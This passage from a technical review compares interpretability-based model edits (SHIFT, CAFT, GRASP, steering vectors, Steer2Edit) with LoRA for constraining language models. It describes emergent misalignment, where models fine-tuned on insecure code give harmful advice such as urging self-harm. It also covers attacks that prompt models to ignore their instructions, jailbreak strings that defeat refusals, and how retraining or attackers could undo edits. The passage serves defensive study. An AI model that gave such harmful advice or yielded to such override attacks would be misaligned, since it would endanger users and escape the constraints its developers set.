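Each v is the direction of a feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The SAE error ε is what the SAE does not reconstruct. Because the researchers keep ε, the sum is exact and the model's behaviour does not change.

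They then choose an output to explain and measure how much each feature affects it. For a question of grammar, the output m could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a feature with activation a is

effect = m(x_clean, with a set to a_patch) − m(x_clean)

Here x_clean is a text such as "The teacher", and a_patch is the feature's activation on a contrasting text, "The teachers". A large effect means that changing this one feature strongly pushes the model towards the plural verb. For biographies, which have no natural contrasting text, the researchers set the feature to zero instead.

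Measuring every effect this way would take too long. The larger of their two models, Gemma-2-2B, has 26 layers with three SAEs each and 16,384 features per SAE, or about 1.28 million features. They therefore estimate the effects from gradients:

estimated effect = (gradient of m with respect to a, at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

If a feature's activation goes from 0 to 4, and m rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all features at once. The formula assumes m changes at a constant rate, and it underestimates effects in the earliest layers. For those layers, the researchers averaged the gradient at ten points between the two activations.

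Finally, they average the effects over many examples and keep the features and error terms whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value. They select the connections between these nodes in a similar way to complete the sparse feature circuit.

To test how much of the behaviour a circuit C explains, they replace everything outside it with average activations and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

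M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully replaced model 0, the faithfulness is 0.75. About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on choosing between singular and plural verbs, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Explaining half of the performance with individual neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. These tests left out the first third of each circuit, where the nodes mostly respond to particular words.

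Removing just a few nodes from a circuit destroyed a model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the error terms left in place. This is encouraging for the commenter's prediction, which depends on finding the whole mechanism. But the test sentences had the same grammatical structures as those used to find the circuits, so the test could not detect a mechanism that only unusual sentences trigger.

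### Deleting the gender features

Marks and colleagues call their editing method SHIFT. They first found the circuit behind the biased classifier's answers, a set of 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged whether the feature was related to profession. One feature responded to words about women in biographies and promoted words such as "husband", so they marked it for deletion. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They set 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original biased biographies with those features still switched off.

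The table shows the percentage of answers on the balanced test set that matched the person's profession, and the percentage that matched their gender. A classifier that ignores gender should match it about 50% of the time. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, such as male nurses.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
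|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features deleted | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons deleted, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Keyword similarity | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
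| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without training on such data itself. The deleted features had to be the right ones, since deleting random features had no effect. Deleting neurons instead of features worked much worse, even though the researchers used the gender labels in the balanced data to choose the neurons. They needed the labels because they could not tell what individual neurons represented.

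The keyword method is a stronger competitor. It describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 words about the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those similarities. On Gemma it beat SHIFT by a wide margin before retraining and was 4.8 points behind afterwards. It needs no SAEs, but someone has to know in advance which words matter. With SHIFT, a person judges each feature in the circuit, and so can also discover a cue that nobody had thought of.

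Marks and colleagues froze Pythia and Gemma and trained only a linear classifier on their activations, so none of the baselines uses LoRA or full fine-tuning. Nothing in the biased biographies would train a LoRA adapter to use profession rather than gender. But SHIFT has an advantage, because the person who inspects the features supplies the information missing from the data. A fairer comparison would put the same human effort into LoRA, for example by having someone find and label a few dozen biographies of male nurses and female professors.

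The "worst group" column is also a much weaker test than worst-case performance, because it reports the lowest of four group averages. At 89.0%, the edited Pythia classifier still mislabels 11% of the biographies in that group, so someone looking for a biography that fools it could easily find one.

### A test that simpler methods pass

Gender is easy to find in a biography because individual words such as "she" and "Mrs" reveal it. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this makes the task too simple to validate the method. It reports a repeat of the Pythia experiment that deleted only the 10 gender features found directly after the embedding, the model's first step, where each token's activations do not yet depend on its neighbours. The classifier reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% when all 55 features were deleted.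 Deleting only the other 45 gave 84%, and accuracy on the worst group fell to 58.5%.

They also tried removing pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training, without using an SAE. A classifier on Pythia's first layer then reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, which is about as good as SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, the figure was 86.5%. The post doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, but recommends testing it on cues that no list of words can capture, such as whether a model that rates answers gives higher scores to correct answers or to flattering ones.

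Later versions of the test replace the human judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes two ways of choosing features automatically. One uses a language model to judge which features are irrelevant, and the other uses a probe trained to predict gender. The second method loses SHIFT's main advantage because the probe needs gender labels. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also uses gender labels to choose features. It repeats the biography test with SAEs specialised in a narrower subject, which captured some of the information that a general SAE had left in its error terms.

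*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, adds product reviews to the biographies and scores each edit by

score = (accuracy after editing − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this measure, Marks and colleagues' deletion of gender features without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia but only (76.0 − 67.7)/(95.0 − 67.7) = 0.30 on Gemma. On Gemma, the larger model, most of the gain in accuracy came from retraining the classifier after the deletion.

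### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) applies the same idea to a whole language model and removes the unwanted directions during training. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025), a post on LessWrong, tests it on emergent misalignment, in which some models fine-tuned to write insecure code also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by advising a user to self-harm. The researchers wanted a model that wrote insecure code but did not misbehave elsewhere.

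They looked for directions that the ordinary fine-tuned model might be using for the misbehaviour. One method used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main directions in which its activations differed from the original model's. The other used SAE features. In both cases they read the texts that activated each direction most strongly, and picked the directions whose texts were about subjects such as crime, violence or secrets. They did not use any examples of the harmful answers they hoped to prevent.

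They then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activations. For a single direction v of length 1, the activations h become

h' = h − (v · h)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h' is (0, 4). The removal also applies to the gradients, so training has to find a solution that doesn't use the removed directions. After training, the model runs with nothing removed. SHIFT, by contrast, has to keep the features switched off whenever the classifier runs, so it is as easy to bypass as steering.

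Compared with standard fine-tuning, CAFT with PCA reduced the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6-fold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. CAFT with SAE features reduced the rate less. The models could still write insecure code. To test whether CAFT simply made models learn less, the researchers trained other models on fewer examples. Those models were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote equally insecure code. Directions chosen by a person worked better than random ones.

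The post also covers multiple-choice tasks in which a cue pointed to the right answer in all the training data but to the wrong answer in the test. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun and ignore gender stereotypes about professions. In another, it saw two questions at once and had to learn which to answer. With ordinary fine-tuning, models mostly learned the wrong rule. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE features worked better than PCA on these tasks. CAFT failed when the two questions were about verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate features for such similar concepts.

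The post does not specify whether its "standard fine-tuning" baseline used LoRA or full fine-tuning. CAFT acts on activations, so a developer could combine it with either. kh4dien and colleagues expect that training on examples of good behaviour would work better than CAFT against emergent misalignment. When such examples are available, ordinary LoRA training therefore remains the baseline to improve on.

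There is some evidence that LoRA is more prone to this problem than full fine-tuning. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training on insecure code with LoRA made 3.41% of a Qwen2.5 chat model's answers misaligned, against 0.34% with full fine-tuning. For the base model, the figures were 1.84% and 0.06%. The difference appeared with all four random seeds. But the paper limits its conclusion to this model and dataset, and other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by fully fine-tuning other models on other data.

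### Blocking only what fine-tuning adds

Removing a concept completely can harm a model's performance if the model needs that concept for its task. A model that cannot represent crime might be worse at recognising fraud. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a developer should leave the concept in place and prevent fine-tuning from making the model rely on it more than it originally did. Their method, GRASP, does not require anyone to label the concept.

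It begins with an ordinary LoRA run. The researchers apply SVD to each matrix's update and keep only the strongest piece, with output direction u and input direction v. They discard the adapter and train a new one from scratch, subtracting from every gradient g its component along that piece:

g' = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The angle brackets stand for the size of that component. The subtraction stops the new adapter from learning the cue but does not erase what the original weights already held along those directions.

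This works only if the strongest piece of the first adapter really is the cue. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that it will be close if the cue affects every example in the same way and the task is more varied:

match ≥ 1 − 2T/(S√k) − noise

The match is 1 if u and v coincide with the cue's directions. S is the average strength of the cue's gradient, T is the strength of the task's gradient, and k is the number of roughly equally strong directions that the task needs. The noise shrinks with more training examples. If the cue is five times as strong as the task and the task needs 16 directions, the match is at least 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9, ignoring noise. If they are equally strong and the task needs four directions, the bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing.

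GRASP removed all the misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code and kept 98% of what the model had learned about the task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. In a third test, fine-tuning on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit had moved a model's answers on unrelated political topics to the right, and GRASP more than halved the shift.

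The theory also suggests why low rank might favour an unwanted cue. If the cue is the strongest and most consistent part of the training signal, an adapter with room for only a few directions may learn it before the details of the task. This would fit the Qwen2.5 result, but nobody has tested it by varying the rank. The theory also suggests a risk in using GRASP on constraints. Refusing plain harmful requests may itself need only about one direction, so the strongest part of a refusal adapter could be the refusal itself, and GRASP would then block the behaviour the developer wanted to teach.

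### Cost and larger circuits

The commenter called sparse feature circuits very resource-intensive, and most of those resources go into training the SAEs. For Pythia-70M, a tiny model by current standards, Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs on about 2 billion tokens each. In the 2024 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, they called this the main bottleneck to applying the method to larger models. However, a developer has to train the SAEs only once per model, and for Gemma-2-2B the researchers could use 78 SAEs that others had already published. These covered the attention, MLP and output of every layer, so the researchers did not have to restrict the study to some of the layers, a limit the commenter thought might be necessary.

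Once the SAEs are available, an edit takes modest compute, and a person must interpret several dozen features. LoRA needs neither SAEs nor anyone to interpret features.

The commenter was partly right about the number of nodes. For verb agreement, explaining most of the behaviour took about five times as many nodes in Gemma as in Pythia, although Gemma has roughly 30 times as many parameters. The circuit for the biography classifier was smaller in Gemma, with 46 features compared with 67 in Pythia. Two models with different kinds of SAE are too few to establish a trend, and both are very small compared with the models that companies now deploy.

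The bigger difficulty is that a person can read only a limited part of a circuit. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for their detailed study of verb agreement until only 86 nodes remained in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so a person who checked every node would still have seen only about a fifth of what the model was doing. That is a weak basis for promising that an edit will hold on every input.

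### Attacks and retraining

Neither Marks and colleagues nor kh4dien and colleagues report searching for inputs that bring the unwanted cue back, or retraining an edited model to restore it. The commenter's prediction that circuits would do far better in the worst case has therefore not been tested on the method it was about. When Marks and colleagues retrained their classifiers on the biased biographies, the classifiers did not go back to relying on gender, but this was a mild test because the gender features stayed switched off and the language model stayed frozen. An attacker with the weights could change both.

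Gender information could also survive the edit in at least two places. SHIFT does not remove the SAE errors, because nobody can interpret them, and in Pythia these errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variation in activations. In Gemma, the researchers also left alone a group of features that respond mainly to the marker at the start of every text. These features can have large effects on the output, but their meaning is unclear. An attacker could look for biographies that exploit any gender information that remains.

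CAFT has a similar weakness. kh4dien and colleagues warn that the directions they remove may be "leaky", leaving the model able to represent the same concept in another way. Even perfect removal rules out only one unwanted solution, and the model might learn another that nobody anticipated. Retraining is probably a more serious threat. Ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code originally produced the misalignment, and nothing in a released CAFT model prevents someone from repeating it without the removal step.

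## Steering towards a concept: LoRA and sparse autoencoders on AxBench

Marks and colleagues did not test SHIFT against LoRA. AxBench, a benchmark developed mainly at Stanford University, does compare LoRA with SAEs, but on nearly the opposite task. Each method has to make a model include a given concept in its answers, even if the question is unrelated to it. Researchers call this steering, whether they do it by prompting the model, changing its weights or changing its activations.

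### How AxBench works

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, took their concepts from the labels of SAE features in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They chose two layers in each model and 500 concepts per layer, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos". They then built 144 training examples for each concept, half of which include the concept. In one example, the response to a request for a list of noble houses in a fantasy series compares the houses to slot machines and roulette chips.

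To test a method, they gave the steered model 10 ordinary instructions per concept. Another language model judged each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later used the same scoring. In one example, they steered a model towards alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against drinking too much. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. When they steered the model towards China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. That answer got 2 for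 the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. Its overall score was 0, because a harmonic mean goes to zero as any one of its parts does.

Methods that add a vector to the activations have an adjustable strength. If the strength is too low, the concept does not appear, and if it is too high, the answer stops making sense. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the one that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on the other five. LoRA and full fine-tuning had no such setting.

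### LoRA well ahead of SAEs

The benchmark covers several ways of changing activations. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds the resulting vector to the activations while the model runs. The SAE method adds the direction of the feature whose label matches the concept. LoReFT, a relative of LoRA, trains a low-rank change to the activations of the prompt's tokens rather than to the weights.

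ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains one vector w both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. For each token with activations h, the detector's reading is max(0, h · w). Training then changes the activations to

h' = h + (average of the k highest readings) × w

If k is 2 and the two highest readings in a text are 3 and 5, the method adds their average times w, or 4w, at every token. Training makes the example answers more likely and penalises the remaining readings, so that only a few tokens have high readings. After training, the user sets the steering strength by hand.

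The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 2. The columns differ in concepts as well as layer, so even prompting scores differently in each.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
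| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoRA's average score for adding a concept was almost four times that of SAEs, the best-known interpretability tool, and LoRA won 82.5% of the concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. It did about as well as full fine-tuning on one set of concepts and somewhat worse on the other, although the researchers had the resources to run full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts per set. The simplest baseline, an instruction written by another language model, beat LoRA on every set of concepts, and by much more on the larger model.

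Poor labels may explain some of the SAEs' low scores. Language models wrote most of the labels, and such labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Wu and colleagues therefore tried a second version, using the training examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. The chance that the feature gave a higher reading for a text with the concept than for one without it rose from about 70% to 92%. But the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157, so a feature that detects a concept well may still be a poor way to make a model talk about it.

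### Choosing SAE features with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in May 2026 that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. For each SAE feature in two layers of Gemma-2-9B, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active. If the share was above a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag, and they scored each pairing of a feature and a tag by

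match = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature picks out, FP the number of untagged posts it picks out, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight c makes false positives count more heavily. It depends on how common the tag is, and is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature picks out 60 of them and 5 other posts. The match is 120/(120 + 50 + 40) = 0.57, but would be 0.73 if c were 1. Jørgensen and Hansen say they needed this weighting for good results, and suggest that it favours features active on posts mainly about a subject over features active on any passing mention.

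Jørgensen and Hansen dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best pairs. When they steered with these features, the average score in several forums was about level with AxBench's score for LoRA. Prompting still did better overall. The gap to prompting mostly closed on the concept score alone, so the rest must come largely from fluency and following instructions. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model, and think it is more useful for research than in products.

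As a control, they steered with 100 random features and the automatic labels for those features. The scores were about as low as in AxBench, so their better results come from the choice of features and labels rather than another difference in the set-up. The features they selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their automatic labels. They could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

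### Whether the two scores are comparable

These results show that some SAE features can steer well. They are much weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not train any adapters and took their LoRA score from the AxBench paper, which used other concepts and slightly different layers.

The change of concepts probably matters most. AxBench chooses the concept first and then tests how well each method produces it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for matching features and tags and tested the best 50, most of them probably easier subjects such as baseball. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the automatic labels, which the researchers attribute to the tags being simpler. LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too. A developer who wants to constrain a model starts with a particular behaviour, and there may be no good feature for it.

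Steering strength is a smaller issue. Jørgensen and Hansen chose it separately for each feature. The AxBench paper describes doing the same for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used a single strength for all features. Choosing strengths separately is therefore not a new advantage for SAEs, but it could still be an advantage over LoRA, whose adapters in AxBench ran at one fixed strength.

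Another paper from the Stanford group suggests that this made little difference on Gemma-2-9B. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, gave LoRA an adjustable strength s, so that each adapted matrix becomes

W' = W + sBA

They trained rank-4 adapters at several strengths and chose the best one for each concept. With the usual training objective, LoRA scored 0.578 and 0.549 on the two sets of concepts for the 9-billion-parameter model, slightly less than in AxBench. On the 2-billion-parameter model, its scores were about 0.08 higher on both sets.

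They also introduced a new objective, RePS, which uses pairs of answers to the same request. One answer, y₊, contains the concept and the other, y₋, does not. With steering switched on, training tries to increase

Δ = β × (log p(y₊) / length of y₊) − (log p(y₋) / length of y₋)

The factor β is at least 1 and grows when the original model assigns the steered answer a very low probability. A second term swaps the roles of the two answers and reverses the steering. For LoRA, s is negative in this term, so the same adapter learns to suppress a concept as well as add it.

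| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| LoRA, usual objective | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| Single vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

The last two columns are for Gemma 3 models, which could write longer answers, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others. LoRA beat prompting on the smallest model but fell far behind it on the larger ones. On those larger models, LoRA also did worse than a single vector added to one layer, although a rank-4 adapter on four layers has much more capacity. Wu, Yu and colleagues think a longer search for good training settings might have helped LoRA. Each adapter was trained on only 72 pairs.

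### Steering with differences between weights

LoRA can also supply the steering direction itself. In weight arithmetic, a developer fine-tunes two copies of a model on the same questions. One copy learns from answers that show some trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other from answers that show its opposite. If the resulting weights are θ₊ and θ₋, the direction for the trait is

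w = θ₊ − θ₋

The developer then adds some multiple of w to the model's weights, or subtracts it to reduce the trait. Because w is the difference between the two copies' weight changes, anything both copies learned, such as the format of the answers, cancels out. If two of the weights change by (3, 2) in one copy and by (−1, 2) in the other, the difference is (4, 0). With LoRA, w has rank at most 2r. Anyone who knows w can undo the addition by subtracting the same multiple.

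Weight steering often generalises further than activation steering. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on sycophancy questions unlike those in training. Weight steering did better, particularly at changing the substance of an answer and not only its tone. It also carried over better to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions when researchers steered models towards malice.

One experiment came closer to testing a constraint. Researchers fine-tuned a model on grade-school mathematics in a way that taught it never to refuse such problems. They then tried to make it refuse harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems, using only refusals of a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions. Weight steering worked, but activation steering based on the same refusals did not. Mixing the refusals into the mathematics training also generalised surprisingly far, so ordinary fine-tuning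 was again a strong baseline. The main comparison included only one kind of activation steering, and the researchers checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

### Withholding a concept under attack

AxBench measures average success at adding a concept, while a constraint usually has to keep something out, which is harder. An answer counts as steered towards gambling if it mentions gambling once, but a single mention in any answer breaks a rule against mentioning it. The AxBench tests also didn't include attempts to defeat the steering.

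Prompting, the best method for adding concepts, needs no training and adds little overhead. *On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) estimates the extra memory for a typical 7-billion-parameter model with a context of about 4,000 tokens. A 100-token instruction adds about 2.5% to the context's memory use, a rank-8 adapter on one layer adds 0.39%, and a single vector adds 0.02%. All three are negligible in most uses. The more serious problem with prompting is that users can override the instruction with their own prompt.

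Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by reversing their steering vectors to suppress concepts. They scored answers as in AxBench but replaced the concept score c with 2 − c, so that an answer without the concept got full marks for that score. On requests that invited an AxBench concept but didn't attack the defence, instructing the model to avoid the concept scored between 1.26 and 1.45, compared with 0.83 to 1.21 for the RePS vectors.

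For the attacks, they switched to 20 rules that a program can check, such as using at least four hashtags or replying only in Spanish. The model had to avoid following these rules while the attacker prompted it to ignore its instructions. The table gives the suppression scores for the two Gemma 3 models.

| Defence | 12B, ordinary request | 12B, attack | 27B, ordinary request | 27B, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
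| Instruction before the request | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the request | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| Steering vector (RePS) | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

The attack cut the vector's scores by less than a quarter. It cut the scores of an instruction placed before the request by 44% on the smaller model and 64% on the larger one, which was presumably also better at following the attacker's instructions. However, the vector's score under attack depended on the layer. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.808 at layer 10 but 0.557 at layer 20, well below the 0.774 for an instruction before the request.

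A different attack filled the prompt with up to 200 examples of answers that broke the rule. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the vector resisted this attack much better than an instruction placed before the request, and about as well as one placed after it. But when the instruction comes after the request, the model sometimes repeats it to the user.

The vectors were best at suppressing things the model rarely does unprompted, such as answering in another language or using emojis. They were poor at suppressing the passive voice or the past tense. The researchers suggest that unusual behaviour gives a clearer training signal. This could be a limitation, because many behaviours that developers want to prevent are hard to separate from normal writing.

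Wu, Yu and colleagues ran these attacks only against single vectors and instructions. They list a full test of suppression with LoRA as future work, so the only evidence of how LoRA would do is its lower scores at adding concepts, and that evidence is weak. The vector results are relevant to the worry that a low-rank constraint may act as a constant push, which a strong enough prompt could overcome. Here a constant push withstood attacks that defeated written instructions, although the attack prompts were not written to defeat the vectors.

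### Turning a refusal vector into a weight edit

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about refusals, contains the comparison that comes closest to the commenter's prediction. It used a steering vector to decide which parts of a model to edit, then tested the edited model and a rank-1 LoRA adapter on jailbreak prompts.

They began with the average difference in activations between answers that refuse and answers that comply. This gives a direction v in each layer. They then treated every attention head and every neuron in the MLPs as a separate component with its own weights W, and changed each one by

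ΔW = λvkᵀ

The change has rank one. The input direction k is the one to which the component already responds most strongly when it writes along v. The size of the change depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α control how strong the edits are and how many components they affect. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 0.3/0.3 = 1, while one with g = 0.1 falls below the threshold of 0.2 and is left unchanged. Without the threshold, every component was edited, and Llama-2-7B-Chat refused almost none of the attack prompts and lost most of its general ability. In the version that worked best, most of the edits to refusal were in a small number of attention heads.

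Half of the attack prompts contained character strings found by search, and the other half contained strings written by a language model trained for the purpose. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat refused the attack prompts, and how often it refused harmless prompts chosen because safety-trained models tend to reject them.

| Version | Refusals of attack prompts (%) | Refusals of harmless prompts (%) |
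|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9 | 60.1 |
| Steering, strength 1.0 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 80.1 | 76.0 |
| Weight edit | 88.1 | 66.4 |

The edit did better than ordinary steering in both respects, but it lowered average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions from 35.5% to 28.0%. On the 70-billion-parameter version, it raised refusals of attack prompts from 66.6% to 97.0% but lowered average accuracy from 51.8% to 35.7%, a drop few developers would accept.

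Rank-1 LoRA, trained on the refusals from the same small dataset, hardly changed how often the models refused attack prompts. It also had little effect when Sun and colleagues used it to make models more truthful or shorten their reasoning. Full fine-tuning did raise the refusal rate, but it often greatly reduced general ability. Taken at face value, these results show an interpretability-based edit clearly outperforming LoRA on adversarial inputs.

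The LoRA baseline looks too weak to settle the matter, though. Sun and colleagues blame the adapter's limited capacity, but rank 1 was enough to teach refusals in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments. The adapter had no visible effect on three different tasks, so it may not have trained properly, perhaps because its learning rate was too low. Sun and colleagues tuned the settings of their own edit on a validation set. A stronger baseline would tune LoRA the same way and train it on a loss designed to resist attacks, as with circuit breakers.

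After the edit, the 7-billion-parameter model still failed to refuse 18.8% of the trained attacker's prompts, and repeated attempts would probably raise that figure.

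## Rewriting one mechanism: parameter decomposition against LoRA

The refusal edit in *Steer2Edit* beat a LoRA adapter that had barely changed the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tested LoRA more fairly in their emoticon experiment, which aimed to make a small model finish every emoticon as a surprised face. They trained their adapters to convergence, penalised side effects at several strengths, and compared the results with a weight edit made by hand. The hand edit relies on adversarial parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's weights into small parts and identifies the inputs on which each part matters.

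### Splitting weights into parts that read and write

SAEs describe a model's activations, which are the results of its computations. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, argues that reading activations does not immediately explain the computations behind them. The new method therefore works on the weights. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts and a remainder:

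W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part has a read direction V and a write direction U. If V · x is 2 for incoming activations x, the part adds 2U to the output. Unlike SVD, parameter decomposition can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and it chooses them by their effect on the model's final output.

A second network, trained at the same time, gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means removing the part at that token should not change the output. Training pushes these values down so that as few parts as possible are important at each token, and also penalizes parts that are important at many tokens.

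Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts across its 24 matrices, but training used only about 10,000 of them, and each token needed 205 on average.

### Removing parts in the worst combination

A test can easily label a part as unused when it is not. Suppose one part raises the score of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a simple test would count neither as needed, although removing only one would change the score. A decomposition could also consist of invented parts, one for every training text, each of which gives the right output for that text alone. It would pass a test that removes all the unused parts together, but its parts would have nothing to do with how the model works.

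The method excludes both cases by requiring that the output stay the same whichever unused parts are missing. It multiplies each part by a number m:

W' = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … + m_ΔΔ, where gᵢ ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1

A part with an importance of 1 has to stay whole, while a part with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. The remainder Δ always counts as removable. Nobody can try every combination, so training uses some random choices of m and some that gradient ascent has made as damaging as possible. For the damaging ones, the aim is

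minimise over U, V and g: max over allowed m of KL(p₀ ‖ p_m)

Here p₀ is the original model's output and p_m is the output with the altered weights. This is the same kind of worst-case loss that Mądry and colleagues used for images, but the adversary changes the weights instead of the input.

The finished decomposition withstands weak attacks but fails badly under stronger ones. The table shows its divergence from the original model after different numbers of steps of searching for a damaging combination.

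| Attack steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. After 160 steps, removing supposedly irrelevant parts made the model much worse than uniform guessing. The supposedly unused parts matter somewhat even without an attack. With only the needed parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

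Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, but they do not want it to be complete. Every part interferes slightly with the others, and a strong enough adversary can add up that noise even when the decomposition describes the model well. They suggest requiring only enough robustness to cover likely edits and the inputs people care about. That is reasonable for ordinary use but less reassuring for a constraint that has to withstand an attacker, who can choose inputs the developer never considered.

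These attacks are also quite different from adversarial prompts, because someone typing into a chat window cannot remove parts of a matrix. A divergence of 40.2 therefore does not mean that some prompt would break an edited model, and a decomposition that survived every removal could still yield an edit that fails on an unusual prompt. The removal test measures whether the researchers have correctly identified which parts the model uses on a given text, which an editor needs to know, but it does not test the edit itself.

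### Editing the emoticon part by hand

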